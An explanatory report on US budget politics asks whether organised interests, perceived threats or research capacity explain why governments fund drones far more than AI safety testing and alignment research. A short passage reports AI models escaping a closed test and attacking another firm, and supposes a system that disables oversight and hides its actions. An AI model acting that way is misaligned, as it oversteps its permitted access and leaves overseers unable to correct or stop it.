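# Do organised interests decide which AI risks governments pay to reduce?

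## What is being compared, and how governments decide what to fund

Governments spend vastly different amounts on the various dangers that artificial intelligence (AI) creates or makes worse. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon unit dating from 2025, develops and fields drones and other uncrewed systems. It received $225.9 million for US fiscal year 2026, which began on 1 October 2025, and DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the Pentagon wants up to $54.6 billion for it in fiscal year 2027. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government's office for testing AI models. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

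The gap is about 23 to one or more than 5,000 to one, depending on which of these numbers one compares. The smaller ratio compares what the two bodies received for the same year, while the larger compares a request for 2027 with a settled amount for 2026. Even the smaller ratio is slightly unfair, since one body buys weapons and the other runs tests. It is fair to ask whether the people who profit from public spending are the reason for gaps of this kind, but we first need to specify which dangers, what kind of spending and which stage of the budget we mean.

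### Three dangers and three kinds of spending

Misuse is harm that people do with AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers suspected state-sponsored groups, commercial spyware vendors and ordinary criminals who used Claude, the company's AI model. One case was a network of fake dating apps meant to defraud their users.

In misalignment, the risk comes from the AI system itself, which pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test it was running, reached the open internet and attacked Hugging Face, another AI firm. OpenAI had not intended the attack. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reports that the models had identified Hugging Face as a likely source of material for completing the test.

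Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, stop or contain an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The Hugging Face attack was a failure of containment, but it falls well short of that definition because OpenAI could still pause some of its training, and did so in August. A so far hypothetical example that would qualify is a system that disables oversight and hides its actions until nobody can shut it down. Misalignment makes loss of control more likely but is not sufficient to cause it. The system would also need the ability to undermine human control, and people would have to deploy it where it had the opportunity. Experts disagree a great deal about how likely this is. Some think human extinction is a plausible result,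 while others expect that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the problem in time. That disagreement matters for the budget comparison because an official who finds the scenario implausible has a reason, independent of lobbying, to spend nothing on preventing it.

The spending also needs sorting, because totals for "AI" or "AI security" often combine money for quite different purposes. Some of it pays for using AI, as in a drone fleet. Some pays for protection against people who use AI, including cyber defence, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling vaccines. Budget labels don't help much in identifying this protective spending. MeriTalk puts the 2027 request for cyber-related activities across the Defense Department at $11.3 billion, but that includes money for US Cyber Command, which conducts attacks as well as defending networks.

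The remaining kind of spending is meant to make AI systems themselves controllable. Its core is alignment research, the study of how to build systems that do what people intend. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also includes research on how to specify what a system is for, verify that it works as specified, and assess the risk of losing control of it. CAISI's $10 million belongs only partly in this category, because CAISI also tests for abilities that would help a criminal or a hostile state.

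Protection and control overlap somewhat. A company that patches its servers is safer both from a thief using a chatbot and from a stray model of the Hugging Face kind. So cyber defence also gives some protection against misaligned systems, at least those too weak to get past it.

The same allowance does not seem right for the drones. A drone budget is meant to keep an adversary from gaining a military advantage by fielding such weapons sooner or in larger numbers, which is a reasonable fear. A defence official who spoke to DefenseScoop pointed to Ukraine, where drones now fight drones cheaply and on a large scale, and said the Pentagon had to work out how to use this to protect its own forces. But every autonomous weapon is one more AI system that somebody must be able to correct and stop, and buying it does not make that easier and may make it harder. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons,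 and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War* quotes a warning that the Pentagon is joining AI-driven targeting to autonomous munitions faster than was envisaged when directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, was written. Part of the $54.6 billion may go to testing and to reliable ways of calling off a weapon, which would count as work on control, but Pentagon officials have said so little about the group that outsiders can hardly tell how large that part is.

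### A dollar's way through Congress

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which belongs to the Commerce Department, so an increase in its funding starts as a line in that department's budget proposal. The Office of Management and Budget, the president's budget staff, helps turn the departments' proposals into a single budget request. The president has to send the request to Congress by the first Monday in February, though the Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Budget Process Timeline* (2023) notes that it may come later. The White House's fact sheet on the 2027 request, for example, is dated April.

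The president's budget request is a set of recommendations and "does not have the force of law" (Saturno, 2023, *A Brief Overview of the Congressional Budget Process*). For 2027 the administration recommended $853.9 million for NIST, less than half of the $1,847.1 million that Congress had provided for 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). Congress often departs from such recommendations. A year earlier the White House had wanted to cut about $490 million from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the main civilian cyber defence agency, and resistance in Congress reduced the proposed cut to between $130 million and $300 million. The White House then asked for an even deeper cut for 2027. Government Executive (2026) links the White House's hostility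 towards CISA to the agency's past work on election security, an example of how a president's grudges, as well as threats or lobbyists, can shape a request.

At this stage, most pressure passes through government agencies. Agencies argue with the budget office, and firms and professional societies lobby the agencies. An outsider with no ally in the department has few ways to influence the decision.

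The next step is authorisation, the law that sets up a programme and permits spending on it. News reports about "funding" often concern only this step. In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would authorise $20 million a year for CAISI, double its 2026 funding, but enacting the bill would not by itself give CAISI any money. Authorisation still matters because the rules of both chambers generally limit appropriations to purposes that Congress has already authorised, and because an authorised amount can serve as a ceiling. Outsiders have more chance to influence authorisation than the request. They can testify at hearings, offer draft text and look for a member willing to propose an amendment.

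Comparisons of AI budgets tend to miss that programmes funded through different appropriations bills do not compete directly for money. When Congress adopts a budget resolution, it sets an overall limit on the spending that it decides each year. The appropriations committees of the two chambers then split the total among their subcommittees, 12 in the Senate (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026), and each subcommittee writes one bill under its own limit. The subcommittee on defence funds the drones, the one on homeland security funds CISA, and the one on commerce, justice and science funds CAISI. The extra dollar for CAISI therefore competes with funding for the space agency, the FBI and the weather service, not with the drones. Anyone who wanted to move a dollar from autonomous weapons to alignment research would have to win the argument when the full committee divides the total, a stage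 that few people outside Congress follow.

Members of Congress submit written requests to the subcommittee for programmes they favour, often at the prompting of a company, a university or an advocacy group. Agency heads argue for their budgets at hearings. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, used his testimony on the 2027 budget to urge members to fund the request in full. Winning money is harder on the chamber floor, because any member can object to an amendment that would take a bill over its spending limit. A member who wanted more for CAISI would probably have to take it from elsewhere in the same bill. Funding ultimately depends on the version that the House and Senate agree on and the president signs, and by that stage the people worth persuading are a small number of negotiators.

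That version does not yet exist for 2027. The Senate committee released the last five of its bills only on 16 November 2026, six weeks into the fiscal year. Its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $81.06 billion for the departments and agencies in that bill, nearly $6 billion more than the administration wanted. The government is running on a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that normally keeps programmes near the previous year's level, until 11 December. Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* describes the final amounts as unsettled, so every 2027 figure, including the $54.6 billion, is still a proposal. Stopgaps also favour established programmes, which carry on while new or growing ones have to wait.

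Two other routes skip parts of this process. One is the earmark, officially "congressionally directed spending", which is money that Congress assigns to a named local project. A university or town asks its own senator or representative to put the project forward, and the member can later take credit for it. NIST, which houses CAISI, runs a *Congressionally Identified Project Program (CIPP)* (2026) for such grants. Earmarks suit projects with a single location, so a laboratory might qualify, but a research agenda spread over a dozen cities would have trouble finding a member to sponsor it.

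The other side route, reconciliation, is for much larger sums. It lets the Senate pass certain tax and spending measures by simple majority after at most 20 hours of debate, whereas most bills in practice need three fifths of the senators to end debate. The White House (2026) relies on it for $350 billion of the $1.5 trillion it wants for defence in 2027. The $350 billion includes all $4.2 billion for a programme called Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure, which had no money in 2026, as the military news site Defence Blog points out. Under reconciliation, it matters more to persuade the majority party's leaders and the committees instructed to write the bill, and the minority party hardly matters if the majority holds together. Reconciliation is also risky, because a programme with no regular appropriation gets nothing if the bill fails.

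In Britain, by contrast, the Treasury settles departments' budgets for several years at a time in a spending review, and Parliament almost never changes the result. Outsiders therefore have to persuade ministers and officials rather than a subcommittee.

### Who might want the dollar

At each of these steps, somebody has to care enough to push for funding. A constituency is a group that gains from a public programme, knows that it gains, and can reward or punish the officials who fund it. If research on loss of control works, almost everyone gains, but the gain is a disaster that does not happen. People rarely notice such benefits, and probably few would change their vote over one. A company with a drone contract knows exactly how much it gains. It remains a constituency whether or not the drones make anyone safer, so the size of a constituency is poor evidence of how serious a danger is.

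Firms are the most obvious organised interests, since they win contracts and can reward legislators with campaign donations or jobs in their districts. Electoral districts gain those jobs and can re-elect or vote out the member who brought them. Government agencies cannot donate or vote, but they gain staff and authority from a bigger budget, and legislators depend on them for information, which gives them some means of helping or hindering officials. Professions can also qualify, such as researchers who depend on grants and have a society to represent them. So can patients who want a cure for a particular disease, and they matter when comparing spending on AI with spending on health. Voters at large have the strongest sanction, but they have the least reason to use it over a single budget line.

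Like the benefits of preventing loss of control, the benefits of making society more resilient to AI-related harms in general are thinly spread, so individual stakeholders may invest too little, according to Bengio and colleagues. Such resilience includes stockpiles of medicines and backups for computer systems. If stockpiles and cyber defence still get public money, the reason may be that companies sell the vaccines and the software, or that the dangers are familiar and officials take them seriously.

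That doubt applies to the whole subject, and there are three explanations to test. One is that constituencies decide, so money goes where organised groups gain from it. Another is that governments respond to the threats they perceive, above all from rival states, in which case the war in Ukraine would explain the drone request better than contractors' influence would. The third is that research can use less public money than drones can. Drones are expensive hardware, whereas research mainly needs salaries and computing time; there may be too few good projects to absorb more money; and AI companies and philanthropists already pay for some of the work. All three explanations can be partly true, but they imply different outcomes. If an industry grew up that sold alignment research to governments, and nothing else changed, public budgets for that research should rise under the first explanation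 and barely move under the second. Under the third, they should rise only if the new firms brought projects that had been missing.

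## The view that organised beneficiaries decide which risks are funded

The economist Mancur Olson set out the reasoning behind this view in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). People with a common interest may not act on it, although economists had often assumed they would. Olson's later encyclopedia entry, *collective action* (2008), explains why, using the example of farmers who would all gain from a tariff on imported crops. One farmer's dues to a lobby will almost certainly not decide whether the tariff passes, and if it does pass, farmers who paid nothing get the higher price too. A self-interested farmer therefore keeps the money, and if enough farmers do the same, there is no lobby, even though they all wanted the tariff.

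Small groups find it easier to organise. If an industry consists of two large firms, each gets half the benefit of any subsidy, so one of them may find it worthwhile to lobby alone. Each also notices what the other does, which lets them bargain over sharing the cost. In a group of a million, each member gets a millionth of the benefit, and nobody notices when one drops out. Consumers and taxpayers are in this position, and Olson points out that there is no major country where most consumers belong to an organisation that works mainly for them.

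Some large groups do organise, which Olson attributes to "selective incentives", rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person contributes. Unions can make membership a condition of employment, and medical associations offer their members journals, referrals and insurance. It is hard to think of a comparable reward for people who merely want AI systems to stay under human control, though a professional society could offer the researchers among them many of the benefits that doctors get.

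### A purchase and a piece of research

Suppose the government is considering buying $100 million of equipment. Split evenly among 150 million taxpayers, the purchase would cost each about 67 cents. A supplier that won half the contract at a 20% margin would make $10 million. Spending $1 million on lobbying is therefore worthwhile for the supplier if it raises the chance of the purchase by more than ten percentage points, whether or not the equipment is useful.

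If a second supplier had the other half, and a $2 million campaign would raise the chance of the purchase by 15 points, each firm could expect to gain $1.5 million from the campaign. Neither would pay for it alone, but they could split the cost because their combined expected gain would be $3 million. Ten equal suppliers could expect to gain only $300,000 each, so at least seven would have to share the cost for the campaign to be worthwhile for them.

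A research programme that would spare the country $10 billion in losses has a benefit a thousand times the first supplier's profit. But divided among 330 million people, that is about $30 each, and nobody can secure that $30 alone. If one person's letter to Congress raised the chance of funding by one in a million, which seems a generous estimate, the letter would be worth three thousandths of a cent to its writer.

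The example assumes that people pay equal taxes, which they don't, though even someone who paid a thousand times the average share would lose only about $670 on the purchase. A more serious complication is that research money has recipients too. Universities employ people on grants and want more grants, and they do lobby. The political scientist Charles Cameron's teaching chapter *Assessing the Lay of the Land* counts the groups listed in a directory of Washington representatives, where the number of education groups rose roughly sevenfold between 1981 and 2006. But the laboratory has less to gain than the equipment supplier, because a grant mostly covers its own costs. If the money goes out in a hundred small grants, no recipient has a stake close to $10 million. A few large institutes that depended on alignment grants would have much more reason to lobby.

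The $30 also leaves out people who do not exist yet. Cameron's chapter gives future victims of gun violence as an example of a poorly organised group, because they don't know they will be victims. Unborn people are even less able to organise, since they cannot vote, donate or find out what is at stake. If losing control of AI ended in human extinction, most of the loss might be theirs. Some living people lobby on behalf of future generations, but Olson's reasoning does little to explain why, because it assumes that people act for their own gain.

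### What legislators and agencies gain

Lobbying works only if officials have a reason to listen. *Congress*, a 1974 book by the political scientist Mayhew about how members pursue re-election, describes one such reason, "credit claiming", in which a member tries to make people believe that he or she personally got the government to do something they like. Hardly anyone believes a member who claims to have curbed inflation, because Congress has 535 members. Members therefore deal in "particularised benefits". These go to a person, group or place small enough for one member to be the recognisable source, and the government appears to hand them out case by case, so that the member seems to have had a part in the decision. A dam is the classic example, and a member may get credit even for a dam that he or she had nothing to do with.

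A member of Congress could claim credit for a drone factory as easily as for a dam, but not for preventing a catastrophe, because voters cannot check whether one was coming or who stopped it. Members can still gain from talking about AI risk. Mayhew calls this "position taking", and it works if voters like the statement, whether or not anything happens afterwards. A speech about runaway AI could please an audience even if the government spends nothing, so hearings and worried statements are poor evidence that Congress will appropriate money.

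Mayhew also gives reasons for caution about the whole argument. Members often seek local benefits without any pressure from organised groups, so money flowing to a district does not prove that anyone lobbied for it. Mayhew also finds it extraordinarily hard to say how much these benefits affect votes. A small, attentive audience can reward work that most voters never hear about. In the 1960s the postal unions closely watched the two committees that handled their pay, and supplied money and volunteers to members who backed them. An AI safety group with a few rich donors could presumably do something similar.

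Government agencies can also be organised beneficiaries. Political scientists call an alliance of an agency, an interest group and a congressional committee an "iron triangle". Adams (1981) applied the term to the Pentagon, its contractors and Congress in *The Politics of Defense Contracting*, a study of the eight most powerful contractors. The Pentagon wants the weapon and its budget. The contractor wants the sale, and can offer jobs and campaign money. Committee members want jobs they can claim credit for, and they depend on the Pentagon for much of what they know about the weapon. All three gain if the purchase goes ahead, and people outside the alliance pay for nearly all of it.

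Some evidence suggests that such supporters help an agency. *Bureaus, Clients, and Congress* (Meier and Van Lohuizen, 1978) studied 20 bureaus of the US Department of Agriculture over fiscal years 1971 to 1976. Bureaus with strong support from interest groups and members of Congress avoided cuts and grew rapidly. But a growing bureau has more to give away and so attracts supporters more easily, which means the support may partly result from the growth. Statistical studies of lobbying have the same problem.

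Defence is the usual example of an iron triangle, but it may be a weak one. In his 1970s essay *The Rise of the Bureaucratic State*, the political scientist James Q. Wilson argued that presidents, rather than the military and its suppliers, had decided the size of the defence budget. US military spending fell from $91 billion in the first quarter of 1945 to slightly more than $10 billion in the second quarter of 1947. Eisenhower chose to hold it to 10% of national output. The Army shrank from 217 manoeuvre battalions in 1969 to 138 in 1972, even though a large arms industry existed by then. Wilson did find that local interests influenced which bases stayed open, since states with powerful senators tended to keep theirs.

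If Wilson was right, constituencies might explain why a drone contract goes to Ohio rather than Texas, but not why the United States spends billions on drones. The figures are not conclusive, though, because many count battalions, ships and aircraft, and Wilson adds that the unit price of equipment was rising as the numbers fell. Suppliers may therefore have lost much less than the armed forces did.

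Public opinion offers another check on this view. Olson observed that a great many people would benefit from peace, but that nobody lobbies for them as effectively as the special interests that sometimes gain from war lobby for themselves. EconLog (2012), an economics blog, used this remark as an exam question and reasoned that, if Olson is right, democracies should often fight unpopular wars that enrich arms companies, while a majority agrees with the peace activists but stays at home. This can be tested by checking whether the wars were unpopular when they began. The same test applies to AI budgets. If most voters want a large drone fleet, its makers face little resistance and their lobbying explains rather little of the spending.

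### AI risks in Wilson's table

In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), a collection on nine regulatory programmes, Wilson went on to sort policies by who bears the costs and who gets the benefits. DeLong (1982) reviewed the collection for lawyers in *Models of Regulation*. Costs and benefits can each be concentrated on a few identifiable groups or spread over the public, which gives four combinations, each with its own kind of politics. The table below adds an AI policy to each combination.

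| | Benefits concentrated | Benefits diffuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs concentrated** | Interest-group politics: compulsory outside audits of AI developers, which auditing firms would sell | Entrepreneurial politics: binding safety rules for AI developers |
| **Costs diffuse** | Client politics: drones and cyber defence software | Majoritarian politics: public research on loss of control |

In client politics, the people who benefit from a programme are organised and the people who pay for it are not, so it meets little resistance. In entrepreneurial politics, a few companies would bear the cost of a rule and fight it, while the public that would benefit is inattentive. The rule passes only if a political entrepreneur finds it worthwhile to mobilise the public. Measures to protect against misuse fall into both categories. A vaccine stockpile benefits its supplier, whereas a duty to screen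 orders for synthetic DNA burdens the companies that make the DNA.

Research on loss of control has few organised supporters, but it has few natural opponents either. An AI company that would fight a safety rule has little reason to fight a research grant, and might welcome one that saved it some work. On this view, such research is underfunded mainly because of neglect, which ought to be easier to overcome than opposition, perhaps with fairly modest effort. But extra money for CAISI usually has to come from another programme in the same bill, so the cost is concentrated on that programme's supporters, who would notice the loss.

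Sorting policies in this way assumes that people know where the costs and benefits will fall. DeLong reports an objection by another reviewer, Schuck, that often nobody does. The objection is fairly strong for loss of control, because experts disagree about whether the danger exists. A voter who does nothing about it may be free-riding in Olson's sense or may not believe in it, and an observer would see the same inaction in both cases.

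Cameron objects that politics itself determines whether benefits are concentrated. Congress could give the same $100 million for research to one prime contractor or to five hundred university groups. Cameron therefore sorts policies by whether their supporters and opponents are organised, which is closer to how this report uses "constituency". This avoids the problem but explains less, because it takes the groups' organisation as given.

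Wilson did not think interests decide everything. According to DeLong, he thought the usual account of capture, in which the regulated industry gets the rules it wants, was much too simple, and he compared a single explanation of regulatory politics to a single explanation of disease. He also thought ideas mattered, including what an agency's executives had learned in college a decade or two earlier. An official who studied computer science might therefore fund alignment research even if no one lobbied for it.

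### Four predictions

If constituencies decide which risks are funded, programmes with local recipients should receive better budgets than other programmes in the same account. Comparing drones with model testing would not test this, because different bills fund them. Within the bill that funds CAISI, money for a named university laboratory should be cut less in a lean year than money for testing AI models, which does little for any district except those where the testers work. If the testing budget grew as fast as funding for local projects in the same bill, that would be evidence against the view.

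The view also predicts that, among the ways of dealing with a single hazard, money will go to those a company can sell. For a dangerous germ, that means a product such as the anthrax vaccine rather than better laboratory practice. For loss of control, it means monitoring software or secure data centres rather than theoretical work on how to tell what an AI system is aiming at. This is probably the most useful of the predictions, because the threat is the same for every option, and an official moved only by the threat would buy whatever worked best. Testing it still requires knowing what would have worked best. A vaccine may get more money than laboratory training because it protects more people, or just because it costs more.

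The view also implies that officials who want money for safety work will justify it in budget papers by the interests of groups that already have influence. A request for model testing would then emphasise export sales or American companies' lead over Chinese ones, and say little about people losing control of AI. But according to Wilson's essay, the US system makes new programmes hard to pass, so their supporters usually have to argue that the public will benefit, and only later does a particular interest keep the programme going. Appeals to the public good in a programme's first years are therefore compatible with the view. Appeals to national security are weak evidence for it, because officials who sincerely feared China would make them too. Appeals to commercial gain would be stronger evidence.

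Finally, funding should outlast fear only where there are suppliers. After a scare, budgets may rise for everything connected with it, but ten years later the purchases should remain while the planning offices and studies have shrunk. Wilson's example of persistence was American agriculture. Between 1950 and 1970 the number of farms fell from about 5.6 million to fewer than 3 million, yet government payments to farmers rose from $283 million to $3.2 billion. Wilson wrote that "a benefit once bestowed cannot easily be withdrawn." Federal support for local anti-poverty programmes did decline, but Wilson thought this almost unique and noted that it took a determined president, whom opponents attacked bitterly in Congress and the courts.

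### When the money comes first

The main objection to this view is that funding often creates organised beneficiaries, rather than the other way round. Political scientists call this policy feedback, and Pierson (1993) reviewed the evidence for it in *When Effect Becomes Cause*.

Pensions for Union veterans of the American Civil War, one of the examples, began as support for men disabled in the war and for the widows of those who had died. The veterans' leading organisation, the Grand Army of the Republic, pressed for more. According to Wilson, Congress backdated the payments in 1879, and in 1890 it dropped the condition that the disability had to come from military service. A year later the commissioner of pensions described his office as the largest executive bureau in the world. This looks like pure client politics, but Pierson, drawing on the work of the sociologist Theda Skocpol, emphasises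 that the veterans became an organised force after Congress had first made the pensions more generous.

Government policy also helped farmers and pensioners organise. Olson wrote that the government had created the Farm Bureau, one of the strongest American farm lobbies. The American Association of Retired Persons (AARP) grew by selling health insurance, which gave people a private reason to join. The insurance was worth buying at first because the elderly had poor coverage, and later because Medicare, the public scheme for them, left gaps.

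The makers of military drones may likewise have a strong lobby because the Pentagon started buying drones for other reasons, such as the war in Ukraine. A survey taken today would find well-organised suppliers next to large budgets, whichever came first. Wilson observed that in the 1960s presidents and their advisers began to spend federal money on poverty, ecology and other national goals that had few if any well-organised constituencies, and that the spending then created them. So governments can start paying for something before anybody has organised to demand it, which is a more serious problem for the view. A small programme of alignment grants, set up by a few worried officials, might in time support enough researchers and companies to defend it.

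Feedback is a weaker objection to a milder version of the view, in which governments take up a risk for many reasons and constituencies decide whether the money continues. The pensions fit that version very well. But Pierson describes another way programmes can last without a lobby. Social Security, the American public pension, uses today's workers' contributions to pay today's pensioners. Switching to private saving would make one generation pay twice, for its parents' retirement and for its own. This is partly why Ronald Reagan could not restructure the system, while Margaret Thatcher, who faced a less mature scheme in Britain, moved a good deal of retirement provision into private hands. An army that has trained its crews and built its depots around one type of drone might keep buying it for a similar reason. Persistent funding that benefits a supplier is therefore weaker support for the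 fourth prediction than it first appears.

Pierson concedes that the evidence for feedback was only illustrative, and suggests how to improve it. Researchers can start with a programme and trace the money, or the formal access to officials, that it gave to particular groups. They can also start with a group, find out what keeps its members together, and check whether a government programme provides it. For AI, this means asking whether the companies now lobbying for military contracts were doing so before the first large appropriation, and how they were funded at the time. The dates can be misleading, since a company may lobby early for a market that it expects to appear anyway.

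Comparing different ways of pursuing the same goal can also help show whether lobbies form before or after the spending. A government can support farmers' incomes by buying surplus crops, propping up prices or sending cheques, and each method may create a different lobby. Similarly, two governments could spend the same amount on alignment research, one through many small grants and the other through contracts with a few firms. If spending creates lobbies, a lobby should appear after the contracts are awarded, and mainly in the country that uses them. If lobbies come first, the firms should have been pressing for contracts before the government chose that method.

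The cleanest evidence would come from a change in a group's influence that had nothing to do with the danger. Suppose a subcommittee chair dies and the successor represents a district with a large AI testing company. If money for testing then rises while the risk from AI and everything else stay the same, the new chair's constituency is the likely cause. In the opposite case, a president starts a programme with no organised backing, and a lobby forms only once the grants go out. Pierson expected this feedback from policy to interest groups to matter most in fields where such groups are not yet well established, because even a small early advantage tends to reinforce itself. Research on loss of control is still such a field, so who gets the first large grants could matter for a long time.

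## The view that perceived threats and rivalry between states decide

Officials may pay to reduce the dangers they fear and understand, and stop when the fear passes. Wilson's figures on American demobilisation after 1945 suggest this explanation, which is simpler than lobbying. US military spending fell again, by about a third after inflation, between the mid-1980s and the late 1990s, as the Soviet Union weakened and broke up.

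Small countries offer another test of whether arms makers drive military spending, since many buy their heavy weapons abroad and have few domestic suppliers to lobby for it. Estonia raised its military spending from about 2% of GDP in 2021 to about 3.4% in 2024, by NATO's estimates. Russia's invasion of Ukraine explains that increase much better than pressure from Estonian arms makers would.

### How a danger gets officials' attention

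Officials know of many more dangers than they spend money to reduce. For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon interviewed people in and around the US government to find out why some issues get attention while others wait for decades. He described three "streams" that run mostly independently. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition they had put up with as a problem, perhaps because a statistic worsens or a disaster happens. In the policy stream, specialists work on proposals, often long before any politician wants one. The proposals that survive tend to be feasible and affordable, and to fit the values of the people who must approve them. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of personnel, the public mood and pressure from organised groups.

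When the streams meet, a "policy window" opens, usually briefly, and somebody has to use it. Kingdon's "policy entrepreneurs" are people who put their own time, reputation and sometimes money into promoting a proposal, hoping to benefit later. They often start with a proposal and then look for a problem to attach it to.

A focusing event, meaning a sudden and visible harm, can create an opportunity for policy change. Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to explain why some disasters change the political agenda and others don't. Such events can also reveal harms that may come later, according to the encyclopedia article *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, so a near miss might sometimes be enough to create that opportunity.

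Cyberattacks have fitted this account for decades. They have victims who can describe what happened, often a suspected state behind them, and agencies such as CISA whose job is to respond. The threat of a hostile army fits even more clearly, since a whole ministry exists to counter it. Loss of control over AI, for most of its history as a concern, had no enemy, no victims and no responsible office. Britain and the United States founded their AI safety institutes only in 2023, and until the incidents of 2026, such as the attack on Hugging Face, warnings rested mainly on arguments and laboratory experiments. An official who wanted to act in 2015 would also have struggled to find a proposal that a department could carry out. These conditions are enough to explain a tiny budget, even without lobbying.

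Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, of the Copenhagen School, put more weight on persuasion. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998) they argued that an issue becomes a security matter when somebody presents it as a threat to the survival of something valued, and an audience accepts that the threat justifies measures outside normal politics. They called this securitisation. Presenting the threat is only a "securitising move", which is more likely to succeed if the speaker has authority and the threat resembles things people already fear, such as tanks.

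In May 2023 hundreds of AI scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This was a securitising move by people with considerable authority, but no government reacted as it would to an invasion. The reason may be one that Copenhagen School scholars gave. They thought threats to a state or nation were easier to securitise than threats to humanity, because rivalry with outsiders strengthens people's sense of belonging together. Unlike a warning about Chinese weapons, a warning about losing control of AI concerns everyone and identifies no foreign rival to fear.

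### An arms race without lobbyists

Rivalry can raise military spending even if nobody lobbies for it. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British mathematician and meteorologist, expressed this in a model of two countries that arm against each other. In the model, a country changes its military spending at the rate

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

where x is its own spending and y is the rival's. The number k measures how strongly it reacts to the rival, a measures how strongly the cost holds it back, and g stands for grievances or ambitions that it would have anyway. If the two countries are alike and a is larger than k, each ends up spending g/(a − k). Suppose that a is 1 and g is $10 billion. Without any reaction to the rival, each country spends $10 billion. If k is 0.5, each spends $20 billion, and if k is 0.8, each spends $50 billion. Once k reaches a, spending rises without limit.

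The model is crude, but it shows how two governments with no arms lobbyists could spend several times what either would spend alone. Military AI seems a likely field for such a race. Neither the United States nor China can easily see how good the other's autonomous weapons are, and software can improve too quickly for outsiders to track it the way they count ships. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee presents its recommendation as a response to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It wants nearly $92 billion more than the administration's discretionary request, for purposes that include drones and counter-drone defences.

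The statement is only moderate evidence that fear of China led to the extra money, because the committee also complains about limits on industrial capacity and calls for steady, predictable increases, which contractors would also want.

Rivalry gives governments much less reason to fund research on loss of control. If American researchers publish a better way of keeping AI systems under control, Chinese developers can use it too, so the research may not extend the American lead and could even look like a distraction from the race. The exception is research that makes weapons more dependable, because an army needs its drones to obey orders whatever the enemy does.

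### Asteroids, a danger with no enemy

Planetary defence is the effort to find asteroids and comets that might hit Earth and, if necessary, deflect them. It is a useful comparison because asteroid and comet impacts involve no enemy and have had very few victims. The first major search for such objects began only in 1973, according to The Space Review's *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research*.

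In the early 1990s George Brown, a physics graduate who chaired the House science committee, became a policy entrepreneur on the asteroid hazard. Morrison (1999), in *Death of US Congressman George E. Brown*, recalls that Brown took a personal interest in it. In 1991 Congress asked NASA, the US space agency, for two studies, one on finding dangerous asteroids and one on diverting or destroying them. At a hearing in 1993 Brown conceded that no asteroid had ever killed any member's friends, relatives or constituents. Morrison (2002), in *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids*, testified that the issue had very little support outside Brown's committee at the time.

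In July 1994 fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter while astronomers watched. Brown's committee then told NASA to catalogue, within ten years, all comets and asteroids wider than a kilometre that cross Earth's orbit. In August NASA appointed eight people to plan the search under Eugene Shoemaker, a co-discoverer of the comet. Kingdon's streams had met, because there was a visible event, a plan left over from the earlier studies, and a sympathetic chairman. But the Democrats lost the House that November and Brown lost the chair. NASA began a sustained search only in 1998, the year two Hollywood films about impacts came out, and spent $3 million to $5 million a year on it.

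By 2002 astronomers had used that small sum to find more than half of the asteroids large enough to cause a global catastrophe. Morrison put each person's risk from such asteroids at about one in a million per year. An official who took the danger seriously could reasonably have thought the programme was dealing with the worst of it.

In 2005 Congress set NASA the much harder target of finding 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres wide by 2020, but provided no money for this. For the next five years the search received less money than NASA's headquarters staff spent on travel, according to Dreier's *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (2019). In 2010 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, concluded that $4 million a year was too little to meet the target, according to ScienceBlog's *Report examines options for detecting and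 countering near-Earth objects*. NASA missed the deadline, and the NASA Office of Inspector General estimated in *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025) that the agency had found only about 45% of these objects by April 2025.

The budget nevertheless grew about fortyfold in the decade to 2019. The table gives Dreier's figures in millions of dollars. DART, the Double Asteroid Redirection Test, was a spacecraft designed to hit an asteroid and change its orbit.

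| Fiscal year | Requested | Received | Of which DART |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 3.7 | 3.7 | – |
| 2010 | 3.8 | 5.8 | – |
| 2011 | 20.8 | 7.8 | – |
| 2012 | 20.4 | 20.4 | – |
| 2013 | 20.5 | 20.5 | – |
| 2014 | 40.5 | 40.5 | – |
| 2015 | 40.0 | 40.0 | – |
| 2016 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 6.4 |
| 2017 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 16.1 |
| 2018 | 50.0 | 76.0 | 41.0 |
| 2019 | 150.0 | 157.0 | 98.0 |

The arguments for searching for asteroids had hardly changed since 2005, so Dreier attributes the budget increases to politics, specifically NASA's plans for astronauts. In 2009 a review for the White House called the programme to return people to the Moon unsustainable and suggested visiting an asteroid on the way to other destinations. Months later the administration dropped the Moon programme and asked for five times as much money to look for asteroids, partly because astronauts might go to one. The next doubling,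 in the 2014 request, came with a plan to tow a small asteroid into lunar orbit for astronauts to explore, and NASA first had to find a suitable one.

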